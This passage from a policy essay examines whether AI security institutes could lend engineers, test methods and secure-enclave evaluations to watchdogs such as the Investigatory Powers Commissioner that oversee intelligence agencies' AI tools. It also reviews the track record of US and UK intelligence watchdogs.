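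Sagar was writing about disputes between a president and Congress. The first two doubts are less serious for a body that measures error rates, because whether a system misplaces 30 percent of its targets is mostly a factual matter. The problem of capture still applies fully, because a captured institute would publish the same clean report on GCHQ as an honest one that found nothing wrong.

The record of one secret reviewer suggests that capture is not inevitable. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed to a panel of executive-branch officials that hears appeals against classification. Between 1996 and 2012 it overturned agencies' decisions completely in 27 percent of its cases and partly in another 41 percent (Aftergood 2014, a review of *Secrets and Leaks*). Some internal reviewers clearly do have reason to favour openness,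 which Sagar had doubted. However, people can appeal only about documents they know or suspect exist. The panel also has an advantage over most secret overseers, because outsiders can count how often it rules against the agencies.

Sagar would still say that any secret decision ends with a person whom nobody outside can review. Steve Vladeck, an American law professor, had argued in Just Security's *Espionage Porn and Democratic Platitudes* that the oversight arrangements Congress made in the 1970s had broken down. Replying in Just Security's *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Sagar cited this problem as a reason to doubt that new ones would do much better. People would have to trust the final decision-maker for some other reason, perhaps because that person was carefully appointed or because several decision-makers had agreed.

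### Giving the public a reason to believe it

Unclassified summaries are the most obvious remedy. Congress has required officials to consider releasing important opinions of the surveillance court. Patel credits the redacted versions with showing the public how some programmes worked and whether agencies followed the rules, and she would like the same for AI. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national-security AI required annual oversight reports, with public versions to the "greatest extent practicable". The memorandum has since been rescinded, and a requirement in statute would be harder to remove.

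Even then, somebody has to decide what the summary leaves out. A summary that says "We found three compliance problems, and the agency has fixed them" could be describing typing errors or years of illegal searches. The institute could at least publish how many people each problem affected and how many paragraphs officials removed. Readers would then know roughly how much they were missing, though not whether officials had a good reason to remove it.

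The institute could also bring in outside members for, say, three years at a time, and let them see everything its permanent staff see. An engineer who will soon return to a university has less reason to please GCHQ and less time to adopt its outlook. But the government would still control the clearances. Discussing a proposal to let independent lawyers argue before the surveillance court, Sagar asked who would monitor the clearances of lawyers who proved "difficult". A government could also keep out people it found awkward by processing their applications slowly. And newcomers would need the permanent staff to tell them where to look. Longer terms would make them more capable but also give them more time to become insiders.

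Full classified reports could go to a committee of legislators that includes the opposition. Its members have a political motive to find fault, and voters can remove them. The institute could explain the technical parts, which would help with Patel's worry that legislators and their staff lack the expertise. But according to the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar rejects relying on a small group of legislators who know all the secrets, because the public cannot see how those legislators conduct their oversight either. An opposition member who thought a report was too soft could say so publicly, but probably could not say why. Deeks adds that both American parties want AI to help the United States compete with China and may have little interest in scrutiny.

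These remedies are more convincing together. If an institute engineer, an outside member and an opposition legislator, each chosen by different people, all signed the same public statement, readers would have the sort of reason for trust that Sagar accepts. They would still have to assume that the agency had shown the signers the complete logs.

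## The case for a limited role in support of other watchdogs

An intelligence agency that decides which logs to hand over can mislead even a careful, independent reader. Some watchdogs have a legal right to demand all the logs, but few of their staff can tell whether an AI system makes too many mistakes or whether its records have gaps. The middle position is to pair such a watchdog with an institute, which would supply test methods, software and expert staff. The watchdog would choose the questions, own the results and publish the findings. NIST already does something similar for face recognition. It measures how often products make mistakes and leaves others to decide how to respond.

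Nobody appears to have proposed this arrangement for the UK institute or the US centre, but several proposals contain parts of it.

### Proposals that come close

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, proposes that AI developers disclose what their systems can do and who uses them, especially in the armed forces. If full publication would be dangerous, the information would go to several trusted groups, including legislators from all the major parties and expert bodies "like AI Safety Institutes". Independent auditors would check that the information was accurate and that any redactions were justified, so that officials without technical training could rely on it. Politicians would then judge information that experts had verified. But developers would have the duty to disclose, and the institutes would receive information rather than run tests for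 a watchdog.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that agencies log everything they do with AI and that the law treat the logs as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious behaviour by an AI system to a court or a congressional committee, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would get more capacity to examine national-security systems. Someone would also have to adapt commercial auditing tools for classified settings. The institutes could do that work, although the article names neither of them.

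The idea of giving overseers better tools is older than the institutes. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (2019), from the research project GUARDINT, recommended that watchdogs connect directly to agencies' working systems to make unannounced checks and partly automate their audits. A few overseers were already using some of the tools it described.

Mingyan Liu makes a related objection to Executive Order 14409 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. Liu wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Security-cleared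 federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Liu's proposal concerns companies' models and would need changes to work for the government's own. Lincoln Laboratory is independent of OpenAI but relies on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The useful part of the proposal is its separation of the people who measure from the people who judge. If the NSA's own systems were being examined, the final decision would also have to move to a watchdog.

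### Britain's existing panel of experts

Britain already has a small version of this arrangement. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has a Technology Advisory Panel of six experts who advise its judges and join inspections of GCHQ, MI5 and the police. Its chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, told Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* that panel members help inspectors phrase a technical question or understand the answer. IPCO contracts each member for 20 days a year, or 120 days in total, which is roughly half of one full-time job, though Calder says she works more than her allotted days. The panel helps oversee three intelligence agencies, which spent £4.5 billion in 2024–25, and hundreds of other public bodies.

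In April 2025 the panel published its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, a list of questions to ask about an AI system from first idea to final use. The questions include what happens when the system flags the wrong person or misses the right one, whether its testing is statistically meaningful, and who may change its settings. According to IPCO, the panel wrote the aid with a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, so an outside institute has already helped this watchdog with methods. The aid contains only questions, but the UK's AI security institute has technical staff who could build the tests to answer them.

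Engineers from the UK institute would also bring a different background. Three of the panel's members are academics, and at least two of the other three had careers at GCHQ. The engineers would still be government employees, but they would not usually be former intelligence officers.

### A test of a search tool

Suppose GCHQ uses an AI tool to search bulk personal datasets, large collections of records mostly about people of no interest to it. Section 229 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to review how the agencies obtain, keep and use such data, so the Commissioner can investigate without anyone's permission. The Commissioner wants to know how often the tool picks out the wrong people and whether it records every search.

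Suppose the Investigatory Powers Commissioner borrows three engineers from the UK institute and appoints them to the Technology Advisory Panel. Section 247 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows the panel as many members as its work requires and gives each member the right to demand documents and information. It does not let them demand access to computer systems, so one of IPCO's judges would have to do that for them.

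The engineers add fictional people to a copy of the data so that they know the right answers and can measure the tool's mistakes. The copy covers 100,000 people, 20 of whom have links to a suspect. The tool finds 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, or about 100 people. An analyst sees about 118 names, of which about 100 are wrong. GCHQ could truthfully report that the tool misclassifies about 0.1 percent of the people it searches, and the Commissioner could truthfully report that about 85 percent of the names it produces are wrong.

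To test the logs, the engineers run 200 searches, a few of them from the account of someone who has left the agency, and write down the time of each. If only 188 appear in the log, the tool has failed to record 6 percent. The Commissioner does not have to take GCHQ's word that the log is complete, because the engineers know what it should contain. The test would still miss a deliberate arrangement to leave certain analysts' searches unrecorded.

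IPCO's judges and inspectors can see everything, including the warrants and the names of real targets. The three engineers see the tool, the test data and the logs, on GCHQ's premises. GCHQ sees the draft report so that it can correct factual errors, but it does not see the test questions in advance. The institute's directors and the ministers above them know only that the engineers are away. The Commissioner signs the report. The engineers sign a technical annex, and nobody may change its figures without their agreement.

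### Where officials could block it

Ministers could refuse to lend the engineers by saying that the institute needed them to test a new model, which might well be true. The engineers would also need Developed Vetting, as all panel members do. IPCO once tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations, but dropped the appointment after MI5 objected to his work with privacy groups. A court later found that the Home Office had unfairly refused his clearance, according to Computer Weekly.

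The Commissioner's remit might not cover some other AI tools. For example, a system that helped GCHQ write reports from news articles might not involve bulk datasets or any of the other powers that the Commissioner must review. Under section 230 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* as Parliament passed it, the Commissioner reviews other intelligence work only if the prime minister directs the Commissioner to do so.

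Publication is the biggest obstacle. Under the part of the Act headed *Reports and investigation and information powers*, the prime minister must publish the Commissioner's annual report but, after consulting the Commissioner, may remove anything that would harm national security or the public interest. Parliament must be told whether anything has been removed. The Commissioner may publish a special report on a single subject, such as this tool, only if the prime minister asks. The Act sets no deadline for these decisions and provides no appeal within that process. The prime minister, to whom the institute also answers, could therefore leave the report unpublished.

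There are two partial ways round this. If Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had asked for the investigation, the prime minister would have to send the committee the parts of the report within its remit, so at least some legislators would read them. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, the Commissioner decides whether to publish the panel's advice, so the public might see a general account of how to test search tools, though almost certainly not the results for GCHQ's tool.

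### Safeguards

Five changes would make the arrangement more credible.

The institute's remit does not cover GCHQ's conduct, but the Commissioner's does, so if the Commissioner commissioned the tests, the institute would need permission only to lend its staff. Governments have widened the Commissioner's remit before. In 2022 they added GCHQ's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose, and in 2024 the armed forces' compliance with policies on surveillance overseas. The Commissioner should also pay for the tests, because the institute could quietly stop them if it were paying. But the Home Office funds the Commissioner's office, IPCO, so Parliament would need to set aside a sum that the department could not cut.

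A separate unit would give the engineers some protection from reprisal. They could serve fixed terms under a manager who did not need GCHQ's help with other projects, and only the Commissioner could send them back early. The Commissioner already has strong protection. Senior judges must recommend the appointment, which lasts three years, and early removal requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. The engineers would still depend on the state for their clearances, so they would need a right to appeal to an independent body if they lost them.

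A time limit on publication review would help protect the freedom to publish. Officials might have 60 days to object to particular passages, after which the rest of the report would come out with the omissions marked. Releasing the whole text automatically would be reckless, because a busy official could miss a real secret. But a deadline would not stop an agency from objecting to every page at the last minute.

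For that reason, the Commissioner would also need the right to appeal against classification. A judge not involved in the investigation could rule on each disputed passage, and the ruling would have to bind the prime minister. The American panel that hears classification appeals has overruled agencies often enough to suggest that this could work. In the GCHQ case, a judge might well release the 85 percent figure but keep the names of the datasets secret.

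A duty to publish an unclassified summary with a fixed list of figures would give outsiders more reason to trust the findings, especially favourable ones, because nobody could publish only the flattering results. The Act already lists what the Commissioner's annual report must contain, such as the number of warrants, and Parliament added an item to the list in 2021. Parliament could add another for AI tools, requiring the error rate under a fixed definition, the share of searches that the tool logged and the number of passages that officials removed.

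Access to the facts would come from the watchdog's legal powers, not from any of these safeguards. Those powers are the best reason to build on an existing watchdog instead of creating a new monitor inside an institute.

The same plan would be harder in the United States, where the centre's staff report informally to the White House. Sharing methods would be safer there than lending staff. The centre has published guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations, which an auditor at the Government Accountability Office can use without the centre's permission.

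### Testing a system without seeing its secrets

Fewer engineers would need clearances if they could test a system without seeing what was inside. The US centre began research on such methods in March 2026, when it signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data its owners cannot share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, for example on measuring how much AI raises productivity, but does not mention oversight of intelligence agencies.

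The method relies on a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each millionaire could send their figure to a sealed computer that reports only who has more, then erases everything.

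For an AI test, one side supplies the model and the other supplies the questions. Before sending anything, each side checks a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The chip signs this fingerprint with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and any change to the software would change the fingerprint. Both sides then encrypt and upload their secrets and review the code that will run. Either side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it, then releases the agreed result, such as a score.

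Staff from the UK institute helped OpenMined and Anthropic try this in 2024. In place of real secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes. The computers needed just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time setting up the test and agreeing on what to run.

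In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions. The method kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's inner workings hidden from the testers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests that it would suit sensitive tests by government bodies.

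In the GCHQ case, the agency would put its tool and data into the enclave, and the Commissioner's engineers would add their questions. The engineers would get an error rate without seeing anyone's travel records, and GCHQ could not prepare the tool for the questions. A university team without top secret clearance might even be able to do the work if someone with clearance helped it write realistic questions.

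The technology has practical limits. Users have to trust that the chip's maker and the computer's host will not work together against them. In the 2026 trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, and also helped to verify the fingerprint. The testers could not inspect all of its code, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. GCHQ would probably insist on using computers in its own buildings, and its staff are among the best in the country at breaking into computers. Whoever hosts the enclave can also switch it off. The trial also ran only a fairly small model on a single graphics chip. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published in January, concluded that such methods needed to become much more efficient before they could handle the most advanced models.

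Even a perfect enclave would prove only that certain software had run on certain data. It could not show that analysts used the same version of the tool, that GCHQ had supplied all the data, that a search was lawful, or what an officer did after seeing a name on the list. An inspector could check the version by comparing the fingerprint of the enclave's software with that of the tool analysts use, but only someone with the power to read files and interview people could answer the other questions.

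### The power to design the test

The main objection to the middle position is that whoever supplies the measurements influences what the watchdog can find. If the engineers test the tool only on English names, the Commissioner will not learn that it mixes up people with Arabic names. This could happen without bad faith, because the UK institute does not focus on bias and may have no suitable test. An institute that wanted to stay on good terms with GCHQ could also choose the definition that gives 0.1 percent over the one that gives 85 percent, and the Commissioner might never hear of the alternative.

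NIST points out that the same accuracy score can be used to describe how a system did on the test items or to estimate how it would do on the wider range of items they represent. Suppose the tool gets 50 of 500 searches wrong. If the engineers chose those searches at random from GCHQ's records, the true error rate is probably between 7 and 13 percent. If they wrote the searches themselves, the result may be a very poor guide to the tool's accuracy in GCHQ's everyday work.

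The best reply is that the watchdog can keep control of these choices. It can set the definitions before anyone sees a result, publish the general method so that critics can challenge it, and pay a university to repeat part of the test. It can also keep the raw results so that another expert can recalculate the figures. The realistic alternative is usually to rely on the agency's own figures, and GCHQ has a much greater stake in those than the institute does.

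This reply works only if the watchdog has people who can recognise a poor test. IPCO's panel could do that. Its six part-time experts cannot test every AI system that the intelligence agencies and police use, but 120 days a year might be enough to check the designs of a few important tests and send back the bad ones.

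## Whether watchdogs with access to secrets report on their own state

Critics of the institutes' security ties expect a watchdog that depends on intelligence agencies to go easy on them, while people who think oversight needs access expect it to find what outsiders could not. The United States and Britain have both had such watchdogs for decades, and their record partly supports both views. Their best-known findings concern phone records, prisoners and databases, not AI, but they had to get their information from the same agencies as an AI institute would, under much the same secrecy rules.

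### Inspectors general after September 2001

The fullest American evidence comes from *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (2012), in which Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar examined five investigations by inspectors general. The investigations covered the detention of hundreds of Muslim immigrants after the September 2001 attacks, the FBI's collection of phone and email records, the CIA's interrogations, the transfer of a Canadian citizen to Syria, and the military's monitoring of protests.

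By law, inspectors general can see classified files and question witnesses inside their agencies. The head of a national-security agency can block an investigation or a report, but must tell Congress. Sinnar found only one use of that power: in the late 1990s the Justice Department delayed a report on how it had handled claims linking the CIA and Nicaraguan rebels to crack cocaine. Inspectors general also report to Congress without clearing their text with the White House, although the rules on classified information still apply.

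The FBI investigation shows how well this can work. Hundreds of times, agents had persuaded phone companies to hand over customers' records by falsely claiming that the matter was urgent and that they had already requested a subpoena. Customers couldn't sue because they didn't know their records had been taken. Agents cut back sharply when they learned that someone was looking into the practice, and the FBI banned it after the Justice Department's inspector general exposed it in 2007.

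The CIA's inspector general had a harder time. His 2004 report found that interrogators had waterboarded one detainee 183 times, although the agency had said it would not repeat the technique to any great extent. The public did not see these findings until President Obama released a redacted version of the report in 2009. The report helped persuade the Justice Department to withdraw its legal approval for harsh interrogations, though new officials later restored it. In 2007 the CIA began investigating the inspector general's own office. Afterward, the office had an ombudsman to hear complaints against it and an official to check the quality of its work.

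Sinnar concluded in *Protecting Rights from Within?* that even the stronger investigations mostly brought no remedy for victims and no consequences for senior officials. They also did little to limit what agencies could do afterward. After the FBI stopped using its false letters, for example, it claimed a new legal basis for asking companies for the same records.

These inspectors general worked under roughly the same law, but their interest in civil liberties varied widely. Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, counted how often the American Civil Liberties Union cited them in press releases on national security between 2001 and 2011. The Justice Department's inspector general was cited 94 times, the CIA's 18, Homeland Security's four and the Defense Department's two. The count partly reflects what the organisation was campaigning about. But the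 Defense Department's inspector general never listed the treatment of detainees among the department's main challenges, even after photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison appeared in 2004.

Much of the difference was due to Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general from 2001 to 2011. Congress had told Fine's office to handle civil-rights complaints. Fine went further and expanded a special investigations unit from five people to about 30, including former prosecutors and civil-rights lawyers. After he left, the office had trouble getting documents. The FBI raised legal objections to handing over grand-jury and surveillance material, and the reviews fell years behind. Congress confirmed the right of access in a 2016 law.

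Inspectors general have little job security. A president can remove one at will after giving Congress notice and reasons, and Trump removed around 20 in his second term. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law by firing several of them without notice, but declined to reinstate them because he could then give notice and fire them again. In *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, Goldsmith thinks it is "largely, but not entirely, correct" that Trump now controls these watchdogs, and blames Congress for much of this.

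### The American privacy board

Congress first set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board inside the White House, whose staff heavily edited the board's first annual report. Its only Democratic member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest in 2007, and Congress then made the board an independent agency. Presidents and senators left it without members for years. Its first full-time chair, David Medine, started work in 2013, a week before the *Guardian* published its first story based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents.

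That story revealed that the NSA was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The board investigated with a staff that had grown to only seven people by the following May. It had a legal right to information from federal agencies, and its members and staff obtained top clearances. Medine also got what he called a "clear understanding" that the White House would not review the substance of the report.

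In January 2014 the board published a 234-page report concluding that no statute authorised the phone-records programme and that it had been of minimal value. The board reviewed all twelve cases that intelligence officials had cited as successes. It found that the programme had not disrupted an attack or uncovered an unknown plot in any of them, though it had arguably helped to identify a terrorism suspect in one. Two months later Obama proposed to end the government's bulk collection, and Congress did so in 2015. Snowden's leaks probably did more than the board to end the collection, but the board's report made it harder for officials to claim that the programme had saved lives.

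In July 2014 the board unanimously found that a second NSA programme, which collected the content of foreigners' messages, was legal and valuable, though parts of it raised privacy concerns. According to Medine, agencies declassified more than 100 facts at the board's request. Civil-liberties groups welcomed the new information but thought the recommendations were too weak.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two of the board's members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and were fired, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair also left, leaving one member, a Republican, on the board. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, but staff could continue work it had already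 approved.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. The law gave members six-year terms but did not explicitly say that a president needed a reason to remove them. In May a judge ruled that the president did need a reason, and ordered the two reinstated. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

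Delay has mattered almost as much as the law, because a president can remove a fixed-term watchdog without winning in court if the case outlasts the watchdog's term. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled in favour of Felten and LeBlanc, but even under its order Felten could serve only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

### The rights office at Homeland Security

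The Department of Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties was a watchdog inside the department that advised its leaders and investigated complaints against its staff. In *Offices of Goodness* (2014), Margo Schlanger, a law professor who ran the office for two years under Obama, uses the title phrase for a small office that promotes a value which matters to Congress or a president but is not central to the agency's mission. She thinks these offices can do some good, but warns that their effectiveness "should not be taken for granted".

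In 2014 the office had about 100 staff and a budget of just over $20 million, and since 2007 it had had a legal right of access to the department's records and personnel. It mainly lacked a way to bypass the department. Its annual reports and congressional testimony needed clearance. Schlanger told Sinnar that she decided the conclusions of the office's policy assessments herself, but the secretary's staff decided whether to publish the assessments written for the secretary.

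The office's 2011 assessment of laptop and phone searches at the border shows how this could go wrong. Civil-liberties groups wanted border officers to have a specific reason for suspicion before searching a device. The office sided with the border agency, partly because officers had told it about successful searches that began with a hunch. Sinnar found no sign that the office had checked those stories, whereas the privacy board later checked the NSA's twelve. The full assessment became public 18 months later, through a freedom-of-information request. Schlanger has defended the assessment's recommendations, which led officers to start recording why they searched a device.

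Some of the office's work had more effect. From 2009 it reviewed thousands of the department's intelligence reports and objected when analysts confused political or religious beliefs with a threat of violence. It gained that power after a bulletin on right-wing extremism angered Republicans in Congress. But one former employee told Sinnar the office had "zero influence" over most of the policies it worked on. Former staff also said law-enforcement agencies did not respect the office because its leaders had no background in security. And some of its outreach to Muslim communities, which began as a way to hear their complaints, came to serve the department's counterterrorism work.

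The Trump administration closed the office on 21 March 2025 and fired most of its roughly 150 staff. The closure froze around 600 investigations, according to ProPublica. ProPublica also reported that in the weeks before, staff had tried to save the office by choosing their words carefully, hesitating to open politically sensitive cases and presenting their work as a way to keep the department out of legal trouble.

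Senators had warned the department beforehand that the law required the office to exist, as Bustillo (2025) reported for NPR. The department had complained that its oversight offices acted as "internal adversaries", but it changed course in May after three groups sued, and then maintained that the offices still existed, according to GovExec (2025). It planned to give the rights office a head, 20 full-time employees and one person to write reports, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires nearly all DHS civil rights and civil liberties employees*. The law had preserved the office's name and about a seventh of its staff. A year after the firings, *Denouncing Into the Void* (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson, 2026) still described them as the dismantling of the department's internal oversight.

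### The Investigatory Powers Commissioner and MI5

Unlike these American bodies, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has judges who must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, including those for MI5. They can therefore refuse warrants to an agency that breaks the rules.

Sir Adrian Fulford, then the commissioner, came close to doing so in 2019. That February, MI5 told him about problems with a computer system holding its surveillance data. MI5 could not be sure where all the data was, who could see it, how widely people had copied it or whether anyone was deleting it on time. Fulford's inspectors visited MI5 the following month with help from his panel of technical experts. They concluded that MI5 had understood some of these risks by January 2018 at the latest, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*.

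MI5 had probably been breaking the law for as long as the commissioner's office had existed. It had assured ministers and judges that it was handling the data properly, and the judges had approved warrants on that basis. Fulford told MI5 that the judges would probably reject future applications involving the system unless he was satisfied that MI5 was complying. MI5 then put substantial resources into fixing the problems, and inspectors spent 48 days checking the fixes. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years.

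Fulford's office published much of this itself, but his strongest language became public through a lawsuit that the campaign group Liberty brought against the government. Heavily redacted documents disclosed in the case showed that he had called MI5's conduct "undoubtedly unlawful" and considered the agency to be, in effect, in "special measures", a British term for the close supervision of failing schools and hospitals.

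A second case concerned an MI5 informant known as Agent X, whose former partner accused him of abuse. MI5 told three courts that it had never confirmed or denied that he was an informant, although one of its officers had told a BBC journalist in a call that he was. The commissioner's inspectors had read an internal MI5 record authorising that disclosure, and said so in a draft report in February 2023, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*. In *Provision of False Evidence by MI5*, a statement to Parliament, Prime Minister Starmer (2025) acknowledged the High Court's finding that MI5 had misled the commissioner as well as the courts. The case is a good argument for letting a watchdog read an agency's files, because the inspectors had found the truth there while MI5 was giving a false account.

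The commissioner could not investigate the false evidence on his own authority. In IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Office* (2025), Sir Brian Leveson, the current commissioner, said that the matter went beyond his legal functions and that he was waiting for a direction from the prime minister. The prime minister gave the direction, and the deputy commissioner's report found "serious and systemic failures", according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). On 8 July 2026 the government received a version cleared for publication, and the commissioner published it eight days later. That was quick, but two courts had already criticised MI5 in public, and trying to suppress the report would have looked very bad.

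Most of what the commissioner publishes is favourable. His office oversees more than 600 public bodies, and the security minister said its report for 2024 was positive about how they had used their powers (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The next annual report was harsher on GCHQ, which could not account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and other storage devices, some of which may hold intercepted data. Martin (2026) reports in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that the commissioner's office was "very concerned" and that the underlying problems had first come up several years earlier. GCHQ admitted that its tracking system had not been good enough.

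### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Parliament has its own watchdog, the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of nine MPs and peers. The prime minister nominates the members, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair. The committee has a legal right to information from the agencies, but a minister can withhold particular material. The prime minister can also remove passages from its reports on security grounds.

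Its most critical work was an inquiry into the treatment of detainees after September 2001. In June 2018 the committee reported 232 cases in which British personnel appeared to have kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. In 28 cases, British agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to operations to move detainees to other countries outside the normal legal process.

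The committee had read tens of thousands of documents, but Theresa May's government would not let it question the officers who had been on the ground. The committee ended the inquiry early because it did not think it could produce a credible full account on those terms. In 2019 the government replaced its guidance on detainees held abroad and decided against a judge-led inquiry. The public therefore learned how many cases there were but not who had been responsible for them.

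The committee's report on Russian interference shows how control over publication can delay findings. Boris Johnson received the report in October 2019, shortly before a general election, but it did not come out until July 2020. Johnson had also wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to become chair. The members instead elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with opposition votes. Lewis's party expelled him from its parliamentary group, but he kept the chair.

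More recently the committee has been worried because its staff work for the Cabinet Office, which also houses some of the intelligence and national-security officials the committee oversees. In May 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, said this arrangement compromised the committee's independence, and warned that a shortage of money could leave it unable to do its job. A year later the government moved the UK AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office.

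### What the critical watchdogs have in common

| Watchdog | Right to see secrets | Control over publication | Main critical finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | In law; some agency heads can block an inquiry if they tell Congress | No White House clearance, but secrecy rules apply | FBI got phone records through false claims | FBI ended the practice |
| US privacy board | In law | The board, within secrecy rules | NSA phone-records programme had no legal basis and little value | Congress ended bulk collection; the board lost its quorum in 2025 |
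| Homeland Security rights office | In law, within its own department | Largely the department | Few in public | Administration fired most staff in 2025 |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | In law | The prime minister, for annual reports | MI5 mishandled surveillance data for years | MI5 repaired its systems; a tribunal ruled against it |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | In law, but ministers can refuse | The prime minister | British personnel kept helping services that mistreated detainees | New guidance; no judge-led inquiry |

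All five watchdogs had a legal right of access, including the rights office, which seldom criticised its department in public. That right therefore cannot explain why only some of them were critical. But the critical ones needed access to do their work. The Parliamentary committee had to stop its inquiry when ministers limited its access, and the Justice Department's inspector general published much less while the FBI was withholding documents.

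Sinnar thinks a watchdog's influence depends on whom it can report to. The rights office mainly advised the department's leaders. Inspectors general and the privacy board could also go to Congress and the public, and they got bigger changes. This seems right, because officials often know that a programme harms people's privacy and have decided to accept the harm. A private memo repeating the point is unlikely to change their minds, whereas a public report makes the programme harder to defend. The British commissioner partly avoided this problem because his judges could withhold warrants. That threat probably did more to make MI5 repair its systems than any annual report could have.

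Secure tenure also seems to help. Fine served through all eight years of the Bush administration, and the board's members had six-year terms. But the events of 2025 showed that American protections were weaker than they looked. Britain's commissioner has stronger protections on paper, because ministers normally cannot remove the commissioner without Parliament's approval, but no government has tested them yet.

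The evidence for outside appointment is more mixed. At the privacy board, the two Republicans, who were the opposition's choices, defended Obama's phone-records programme, while the other three members condemned it. The members' careers predicted their views better than the party that had chosen them. Both Republicans had worked in George W. Bush's Justice Department, where they had helped to expand the security agencies' powers, and one of the three critics came from a privacy group.

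There are too few watchdogs to say how much each feature contributed, especially since several of the features tend to occur together. The same legal powers can also produce very different results depending on who holds them, as the inspectors general show.

The AI institutes have almost none of these features. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre has a legal right to see an intelligence agency's records or a head whose job is protected from the government of the day. The UK institute can publish its tests of companies' models, but the US centre must follow White House instructions on what it releases. Both are most like the Homeland Security rights office, because they sit inside the government, advise it and depend on other officials' cooperation. Their legal position is weaker than that office's was, because Congress had given it a mandate to examine its own department's conduct.

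AI security institutes do have one advantage over the rights office. Security officials could dismiss the office's lawyers as people who did not understand the work, but they would find it harder to dismiss engineers who test the most advanced AI models. The UK institute also has more than ten times as many technical staff as the privacy board had employees in 2014. Such staff would have been useful at MI5, where nobody fully understood the computer system that caused the trouble.

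### Abuses that are missing from the record

This record consists of abuses that somebody eventually discovered. If a watchdog missed an abuse, or found it and agreed to keep quiet, there is no report to count.

Some known cases suggest that watchdogs miss a lot. In 2007 the Intelligence and Security Committee, which had been given access to secrets, reported that it had found no evidence that British agencies were directly complicit in the secret transfer of detainees by the United States. Four years later, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, researchers found letters in Tripoli showing that the committee's conclusion was wrong. MI6 had helped to deliver a Libyan dissident, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, to Gaddafi's government in 2004.

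Sources outside the watchdogs exposed several of the later scandals. Snowden revealed the phone-records programme, MI5 disclosed its own data problem, and a BBC journalist knew that MI5's evidence about Agent X was false. The FBI's false letters are the clearest example of an abuse that a watchdog found through its own audit. Watchdogs were still useful in the other cases, because a leak seldom gives the whole story, and the privacy board could check claims that a newspaper could not. But these cases suggest that cleared watchdogs are better at investigating a known problem than at discovering one.

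Sinnar studied inspectors general who had investigated abuses of rights, but many others never did, so her examples may overrate inspectors general as a group. An adviser who talks an agency out of a bad idea may leave no public trace, so the record probably underrates offices like Schlanger's. Nobody can say which error is larger.

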